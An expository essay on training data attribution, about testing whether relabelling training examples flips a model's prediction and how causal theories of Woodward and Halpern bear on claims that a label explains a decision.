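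Adding up effects works better for predicting averages over many training runs. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted, for each test image, a weighted sum of which training images were present. On new random halves, the sums had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of real networks. The researchers then used the sums to choose which training images to remove or mislabel. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen images was enough to make the prediction wrong, and so was mislabelling just 35, or 0.07% of the training data.

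Testing an estimate on random halves of the training data is less demanding than testing it on a set chosen for its effect. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and that retraining became more likely to lead to a different minimum. Knowing the exact effect of each single change does not solve the problem either. Leave-one-out retraining measures those effects, but in boosted trees the sets chosen with it were poor.

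### Two trainings on the same data

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect can disagree with a single retrained model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output for test case $q$ after training on data $S$ as

$$f_q(S, \xi) = F_q(S) + \varepsilon_q(S, \xi),$$

where $F_q(S)$ is the average over training runs, $\xi$ stands for random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of examples, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the deviation they cause. All test cases share the same run, so their deviations are correlated. If one retrained model flips ten similar posts, that may be a single accident and not ten pieces of evidence.

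The deviations can be large. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) altered inputs until a network changed its decision, then gave them to networks that differed only in the random seed or in one training example. The decisions disagreed up to 94% of the time. Such inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, so one would expect far less disagreement on ordinary inputs. But predictions near a boundary are also the easiest to flip with a few label edits, so training noise is likely to be worst for the predictions that edits seem most able to change.

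Attribution scores also vary between runs, so *f-INE* (2025) defines an example's influence by how easily one can tell apart the distributions of results with and without it. In Li and colleagues' retraining results, removing a random 10% of the noisy CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 2.6. The removed data can hardly explain why the smaller removal lowered accuracy more.

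Averaging over runs can recover a small effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation of nearly 90% between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects in a small network, but only with hundreds of seeds.

Fixing the seed partly solves the problem. If two runs share every random choice and differ only in the edited labels, the edit caused any difference between them. *MAGIC* distinguishes the question about one particular model from the question about training in general, and this comparison answers the first. But a tiny disturbance can grow over thousands of steps, so many other edits might have flipped the same prediction. If so, the flip shows that the prediction was unstable, not that these particular labels supported it.

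### A test with seeds and random edits

In a sound test, the researcher uses the same set of seeds to train models on the original labels, on the edited labels, and on labels with the same number of random edits. The random edits should change the same classes in the same direction, because changing 20 "hate" labels to "harmless" shifts the overall balance whichever posts they belong to. Each seed should get a new random set so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual draw. The edits being tested must also be fixed before the test or chosen with other seeds, because repeatedly trying edits and retraining until the prediction flips will sometimes succeed by chance.

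Sharing seeds makes the comparison more precise if the paired runs stay similar. With $S$ seeds, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{S},$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the spreads without and with the edits and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. Label edits suit this design, because the number and order of examples stay the same. On hardware that gives repeatable results, the two runs are identical until the first edited example appears.

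Suppose a network classifies a post as hate, and a researcher estimates that changing 20 training labels would reverse this. To check, the researcher trains 20 models on the original labels and 20 on the edited labels.

| Training labels | Predict hate | Predict harmless | Flips from hate to harmless | Flips from harmless to hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 3 | – | – |
| 20 chosen edits | 5 | 15 | 13 of 17 | 1 of 3 |
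| 20 random edits | 15 | 5 | 4 of 17 | 2 of 3 |

The flip rate is 76% for the chosen edits and 24% for the random ones. Someone who tested random edits with a single seed would have had about a one in four chance of seeing a hate prediction flip. Even among models trained on the original labels, 27% of pairs disagree about the post.

The chosen edits caused 13 flips towards harmless and one towards hate. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. With the chosen edits, 25% of the models predict hate, compared with 75% with the random ones. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 if the two groups are treated as independent. The evidence that these labels matter is strong, but the size of their effect is uncertain. With five seeds instead of 20, the margin would be twice as wide.

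### Which controls the edit studies used

Yang and colleagues didn't need to retrain with different random seeds, because their logistic regression has a single minimum and training gives the same result every time. They also relabelled random sets of movie reviews, which changed the predicted probability less than relabelling the sets they had chosen.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang used one fixed seed for their small neural networks, so any single flip on their list might disappear with another seed. Random search flipped far fewer predictions with the same number of attempts, so repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain their method's advantage.

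Luo and colleagues rewrote responses in several random sets and report 95% intervals. Every run used the same order of examples, so the intervals reflect variation between random sets but not between training orders. Repeating the runs with a second order would be a useful check on the smaller gains.

The removal experiment in *LoRIF*, which used 50 seeds, comes closer to a full test. For each seed, the models trained with and without an example had the same initial parameters, data order and batches. *LoRIF* also picked the examples to remove before computing any scores and switched off sources of randomness in the hardware and the network.

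A comparable test of label edits is practical for small networks. Ilyas and colleagues could train a model on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds. At that speed, the 60 runs in the invented example would take just over half an hour on the full dataset.

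## Whether the effect of an edit explains the original prediction

A well-controlled test can show that a model trained with a different label would have made a different prediction. Whether the original label explains the original prediction also depends on what counts as a cause, a question that philosophers and computer scientists have mostly studied through examples about elections, fires and broken bottles.

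### Training as a repeatable experiment

A developer can test the claim "had this label been different, the prediction would have been different" by training the model again with that label changed. Such a test is usually impossible for claims about what would have happened, because most events happen only once.

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward worked out in detail, is the account of causation that best fits label edits. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in a suitably isolated way would change Y. Such a change is called an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's four conditions for one. For a label edit, X is the label, Y is the prediction for the test case, and the intervention is overwriting the label.

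| Condition on the intervention | What it requires of a label edit |
|---|---|
| It alone sets the value of the cause | The new label replaces whatever the annotator chose |
| It affects the outcome only through the cause | The editor does not also correct the text or reorder the examples |
| Nothing that prompted it affects the outcome by another route | The review that led to the edit did not also lead to a larger model |
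| It leaves the outcome's other causes as they were | All inputs, all other labels and the training process stay the same |

Overwriting one label in a dataset avoids misleading comparisons because the original and edited versions differ only in that label. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but turning the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. Similarly, if one post has different labels in two datasets, different annotators probably worked on them, and many other labels will differ too. Models trained on the two datasets might disagree about a test case for any of these reasons.

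Interventionists measure the effect of X as the difference between two settings of X in the same circumstances $B$:

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B},$$

where $do(x)$ means that an intervention sets X to $x$. If $x$ is the new label, $x'$ the old one, and $B$ the rest of the data and the training process, this is the effect of a label edit. When training involves chance, the expected value of Y takes the place of Y. Retraining after an edit therefore measures a causal effect in the standard sense of the term.

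Someone who asks why a model classified their post as hate is asking what caused a particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates such questions from general ones, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. The usual legal test for a particular event is whether it would have happened but for the supposed cause. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under all three versions of the formal definition he compares. If changing a single label flips the prediction, the original label was therefore a cause of the original prediction, but causes are harder to identify when no single edit flips it.

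### Three neighbours with the same label

Suppose a classifier gives each test case the majority label of the three training examples with the most similar inputs, and all three have the label "yes". Label edits don't change the inputs, so the three neighbours stay the same after any edit. Changing one of their labels still leaves a majority for "yes", so it takes two changes to make the prediction "no". Any of the three possible pairs will do, so the test case has three equally small flipping sets.

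Any two of the three labels are enough for a "yes" prediction, so changing only one doesn't change the prediction. The but-for test therefore implies that none of the labels caused it, although nothing else determined it. This situation is called overdetermination.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* handles such cases by testing a supposed cause in altered circumstances. If the second neighbour's label were "no", the prediction would depend on the first neighbour's label, so the first label is a cause. The other two labels are causes by the same reasoning. The definition also requires that the prediction stay "yes" in the altered circumstances if the first label stays "yes".

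Halpern's 2015 version does not allow such changes to other variables, which may only be held at their actual values. The prediction then changes only when two labels are treated together as the supposed cause, so each pair is a cause and each label is only part of one.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

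where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause alone. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a degree of 1 and each losing vote a degree of 0. The verdicts for the three neighbours are as follows.

| Labels | Smallest flipping sets | Causes, original definition | Causes, 2015 definition | Degrees of responsibility |
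|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | Each of the three pairs | Each label | Each pair | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| yes, yes, no | Each "yes" label alone | Each "yes" label | Each "yes" label | 1, 1, 0 |

These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.5 in one row and 2 in the other. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. A degree of 1/2 means that one other label would have to change before this one became decisive. With two classes, every label in a smallest flipping set of $m$ labels has a degree of $1/m$, because changing the other $m - 1$ makes it decisive.

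### Flipping sets as causes

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, if an account of a prediction mentions only the labels and the outcome, a cause is any set of labels whose change flips the prediction, provided that no label can be left out. A smallest flipping set always qualifies, so a search that finds one has found a cause, but there may be many others. With eleven neighbours all labelled "yes", any six form a smallest flipping set, so there are 462 such sets. *What caused what?* (2017) suggests that one such set is the actual cause but that nothing determines which. A search program returns whichever set its ranking reaches first.

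Some causes never appear in a smallest set, so someone who sees only that set would not learn about them. In the earlier regression with four training examples, the smallest set held only the label at $x = 4$. Changing both labels at $x = 2$ could also reverse the prediction, but changing either one alone could not, so together they are also a cause, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

A reported set can also contain labels that weren't needed to flip the prediction. Halpern's definition of a cause excludes unnecessary members, since otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Kim and colleagues add labels to the set in ranked order until the prediction flips. The last label added must have been necessary, but some of the earlier ones may not have been. To find out, one can restore each label in turn and retrain, which takes one extra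 training run per label.

A flipping set is also not the same as the set of labels that was enough to produce the prediction. If 17 of 19 neighbours have the label "yes", changing eight of those labels to "no" reverses the majority, but a "yes" majority requires ten "yes" labels.

Part of a cause may even have opposed the outcome when the rule is more complicated than a majority vote. Halpern discusses five people deciding whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree with each other but not with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. Changing the second and third votes together reverses the result, but changing either one alone does not. The third vote is therefore part of a cause of going, although it was a vote to stay. *Causal Sufficiency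 and Actual Causation* (2021) uses this kind of case against Halpern's suggestion that "part of a cause" can be read simply as "cause", because every vote would then count as a cause. Training a model is much more complicated than counting votes, so a label may belong to a set whose change flips the prediction, but that doesn't prove the label supported the prediction.

### When no single change matters

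Overdetermination probably becomes more common as datasets grow. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, studied it in image generators. They built each generator from about twenty smaller models trained on different, overlapping parts of the data, so they could remove a source of images without retraining by switching off every model trained on it. For a generator of black-and-white digits, they divided 59,984 training images into 190 sources. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed. In generators whose images have continuous shades, exact matches are unlikely, but the largest change from removing any one source shrank as the training set grew.

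Dai and Gifford call the 14 digits unattributable, and argue that each unchanged result refutes the claim that the removed source was responsible. That inference is too strong, because in the example of the three neighbours no single label is necessary for the prediction, yet the labels jointly determine it. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they did not remove several sources at once. They also removed sources rather than relabelling them, and label edits might leave predictions unchanged at a different rate.

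Research on the inner workings of neural networks has the same problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that testing a network's components one at a time systematically misses causes that can substitute for each other. Mueller recommends testing components in combination and in both directions, by switching off active components and switching on inactive ones. For labels, the second direction means starting with all the suspect labels changed and restoring them. If three neighbours all start at "no", restoring one "yes" doesn't change the prediction, but restoring two does. Geneticists use similar combined tests to find out whether one gene takes over when another is inactive.

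Mueller also points out that causes in a neural network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Looking at the model's score as well as the predicted class therefore helps. In the unanimous vote, changing one label lowers the share of "yes" from 100% to 67%, so each label passes the but-for test for that share. This works less well when the score has levelled off, for example when many labels have pushed a probability so close to 1 that losing one hardly lowers it.

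### Evidence that was never there

Even when one edit flips a prediction, one can object that much of the change comes from the new label rather than from the loss of the original one. If three neighbours vote two to one for "yes", changing one "yes" to "no" makes the vote two to one for "no", whereas ignoring that neighbour's label would only produce a tie. Half of the swing therefore comes from a "no" that was never in the training data. The proportion can be far higher, as when relabelling the perfectly fitted example changed a great deal although removing it changed nothing.

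An interventionist would answer that every causal claim compares two values, and that a missing label is just another value to compare with. The prediction did depend on the label being "yes" rather than "no". If "no" is the correct label, the model should have been trained on it, and a person affected by the mistake needs this comparison. If "no" is an arbitrary choice, a report should also give the effect of removing the example, so that readers can see how much of the edit's effect is due to the original label.

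### Fragile predictions

In a vote of 51 to 50 among 101 neighbours, each of the 51 majority labels has a degree of responsibility of 1. In a unanimous vote among three neighbours, each label has a degree of only 1/2, though it supplies a third of the support. A high degree of responsibility may therefore reflect only a close vote. Kim and colleagues interpret predictions that flip when a single label changes as a sign of how fragile decision boundaries can be. Telling someone that one training example explains a decision would be misleading if changing any of fifty others would have had the same effect.

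All 51 labels are still causes of the result, so the claim about any one of them is true but incomplete. One can complete it by adding how many other single edits, or random sets of the same size, also flip the prediction. Using their ranking, Kim and colleagues also found flips for test cases far from the decision boundary, and did so more reliably than with random search.

They also compare the relabelled examples with the test case and treat close similarity as a sign that a flipping set is meaningful. For one defendant in the Compas data on reoffending, their set contained two training examples, one identical to the defendant and one with two fewer prior offences. Random search picked a less similar person, from a different age group and with no prior offences. Similarity makes a set easier to understand, but it is weak evidence that those examples caused the prediction. Dai and Gifford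 found that when the training set was large, removing a training image very close to a generated one might not visibly change the output.

### Different from what?

A label can be changed in several ways. Suppose three neighbours have the labels "hate speech", "hate speech" and "offensive". Changing one "hate speech" label to "offensive" makes "offensive" the majority, while changing it to "normal" produces a three-way tie. On the interventionist reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "if A or B were the case, C would be" is true only if C would follow from A and would also follow from B. "Had this label been different, the prediction would have been different" is therefore true only if both changes would alter the prediction. Naming the new label limits the claim to one change.

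Whether label edits explain a prediction also depends on the alternative outcome it is compared with. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a model proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee, and plausible changes to the salaries in the training data could move that figure anywhere between $68,000 and $83,000. Such changes can explain why the offer was $73,000 rather than $80,000, but not why it was $73,000 rather than $90,000, which is outside that range.

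Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, a label that nobody used can affect which labels count as causes. Halpern cites an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if there is also a third candidate for whom nobody voted. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, a losing voter could have forced a tie by switching too. By the same reasoning, two "offensive" labels could count as causes of a "hate speech" prediction merely because "normal" was an option. The 2015 definition avoids this result.

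None of this makes label edits unusual. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) draw on psychological research to argue that people understand the causes of behaviour by comparing it with an alternative. Someone contesting a decision usually has a specific alternative in mind, such as a loan being approved instead of refused.

### The annotator behind the label

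Overwriting a label sets its value independently of the annotator who chose it. This isolates the label's effect on the prediction, but doesn't show what would have happened with a different annotator. An annotator without a particular bias would have labeled many examples differently. Meyer and colleagues note that one can know that discrimination affects salaries in general and still find it very hard to tell whether it affected a particular salary.

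The two questions can have different answers. In the regression with four examples, correcting only the label at $x = 4$ reversed the decision, but correcting the labels at both $x = 1$ and $x = 4$ did not. If one careless annotator made both mistakes, the carelessness caused the wrong label at $x = 4$, and that label was a but-for cause of the decision, but the decision did not depend on the carelessness. Mueller gives a standard example: a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.

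An annotator can also matter more than any single label. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes an 11–0 election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The voter with eight votes has a degree of responsibility of 1, whereas eleven voters with one vote each would have a degree of only 1/6. Similarly, if one annotator gave eight of eleven unanimous labels, editing one label at a time would make each label look unimportant.

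The remedy is a larger edit. If the records show who assigned each label, a second annotator can relabel everything the first one labelled, and the developer can retrain the model on the new labels. This tests the effect of the first annotator's judgment, including the labels whose correction would count against the person complaining.

### Data and mechanism

An edit identifies data that a prediction depended on, but it doesn't show how the model used them. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that crashes after debris on its camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50. The debris is a cause in the outside world, and the misread sign is how the car's software represented that world. They argue that people who learn only part of such a story fill in the rest themselves, perhaps wrongly. A student who learns that a training essay about libraries affected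 the grade of an essay about a roller coaster has to guess why. The two essays may share a sentence structure, or the training essay may have shifted the standard for every essay.

A causal claim can be true without any account of the mechanism. Interventionists count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, although nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. Someone contesting a decision may need to know only that the labels mattered, but predicting how the model will treat other cases requires a fuller understanding. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing that understanding against further cases. Here, that could mean changing the student's essay or editing other training essays, then checking whether the results are as expected.

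Researchers can also intervene inside the model with activation patching, which Mueller describes. They copy one component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and observe how the output changes. Doing this separately in a model trained with the old label and in one trained with the new label could help show what the edit altered, though these tests can again miss components that substitute for each other.

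Including the mechanism can also change whether a label counts as a full cause. In the unanimous vote, we can add variables that record whether all three neighbours or only a particular pair decided the result. Each label then becomes a full cause under the 2015 definition, because without it the same prediction would have come about in a different way. Halpern defends this consequence in a similar example about a forest fire, arguing that someone who includes such variables cares how the outcome came about.

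### A different meaning of "counterfactual"

Kim and colleagues call relabelled training data that flip a prediction a "counterfactual dataset", but they define "counterfactual" in an unusual way. They trace the word to mathematical logic, where "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". The second statement is the contrapositive of the first, and it does not describe what would have happened in other circumstances.

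Counterfactual sentences don't follow this rule. In the unanimous vote, if the first label had been "no", the prediction would still have been "yes". The contrapositive is that if the prediction had been "no", the first label would have been "yes". But for the prediction to be "no", at least two labels would have had to be "no", and the first could have been one of them.

The distinction matters because Kim and colleagues use contraposition to argue about fairness. If one assumes that training and prediction are fair, they write, the changed dataset "can serve as a counterexample to that claim." This argument works only if no permitted edit changes the prediction when the process is fair. That premise is too strong because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, some predictions will almost surely change when labels do. Otherwise, the model would not depend on its training data. When an edit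 changes a prediction, the prediction depends on labels that someone suspects of bias. Showing that the prediction is unfair also requires evidence that those labels are biased, and the rules Kim and colleagues use select labels without checking them for bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously of "potentially unfair" predictions.

### What a person contesting a decision may conclude

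Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. A reviewer confirms that two training labels are wrong, and a model retrained with both corrected approves the loan. The applicant may conclude that the refusal depended on errors and that the bank's method would have approved the loan if the labels had been right. This assumes that the reviewer also looked for errors whose correction would favor refusal, and that the result holds across training runs. The approval doesn't show that the applicant would repay the loan, since a model trained on correct labels can still be wrong.

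Overdetermination gives the bank a misleading defence. Suppose three neighbours decide the case and all three have wrong labels. If someone complains about one label, the bank can truthfully say that correcting it would not change the decision. But correcting all three would reverse it. A reviewer should therefore correct all the known errors together before calling any of them harmless.

If nobody has verified the labels, the applicant can conclude only that changing certain unchecked labels would have changed the decision. That is a good reason to ask for a check, particularly if the set of labels is small and few random sets of that size have the same effect, but it is not evidence that the refusal was wrong. When plausible label changes could reverse a prediction, Meyer and colleagues suggest passing the case to a human, declining to use the model, or granting the most favourable outcome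 within the possible range. They add that granting everyone the most favourable outcome is probably not feasible when the resource is limited, as loans are. Where annotators disagreed and both answers were defensible, the applicant can say that the decision depended on how someone settled the disagreement.

These conclusions don't settle who is to blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, so a degree of responsibility is not a moral judgment. They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew or ought to have known. If only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has a loaded rifle and nobody knows which one, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, a bank that ignored warnings about its labels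 is more to blame than one that had no reason to doubt them, even if the same errors caused the same refusal.

### Wording the result

The word "because" is safe only when the evidence includes retraining and the sentence names the alternative label. Other evidence supports other wordings.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| An estimate without retraining | "Changing this label to 'no' would lower the score by an estimated 0.1." |
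| One edit flips the prediction, with all random choices held fixed | "In this training run, the model predicted 'yes' because this label was 'yes' and not 'no'." |
| The edit has been tested over many paired runs | "Changing this label to 'no' lowers the share of runs that predict 'yes' from 85% to 25%." |
| A set of edits flips the prediction, and no part of the set does | "These labels were jointly a cause of the prediction, and other sets may have been too." |
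| No single edit flips the prediction | "No single label was necessary for this prediction." |
| A proof covers every change to at most $r$ labels | "No change to $r$ or fewer labels would have altered this prediction." |
| Correcting all known errors together reverses the decision | "The decision depended on labelling errors." |
| Changing labels that nobody has verified reverses the decision | "The decision depended on these labels, which may or may not be correct." |
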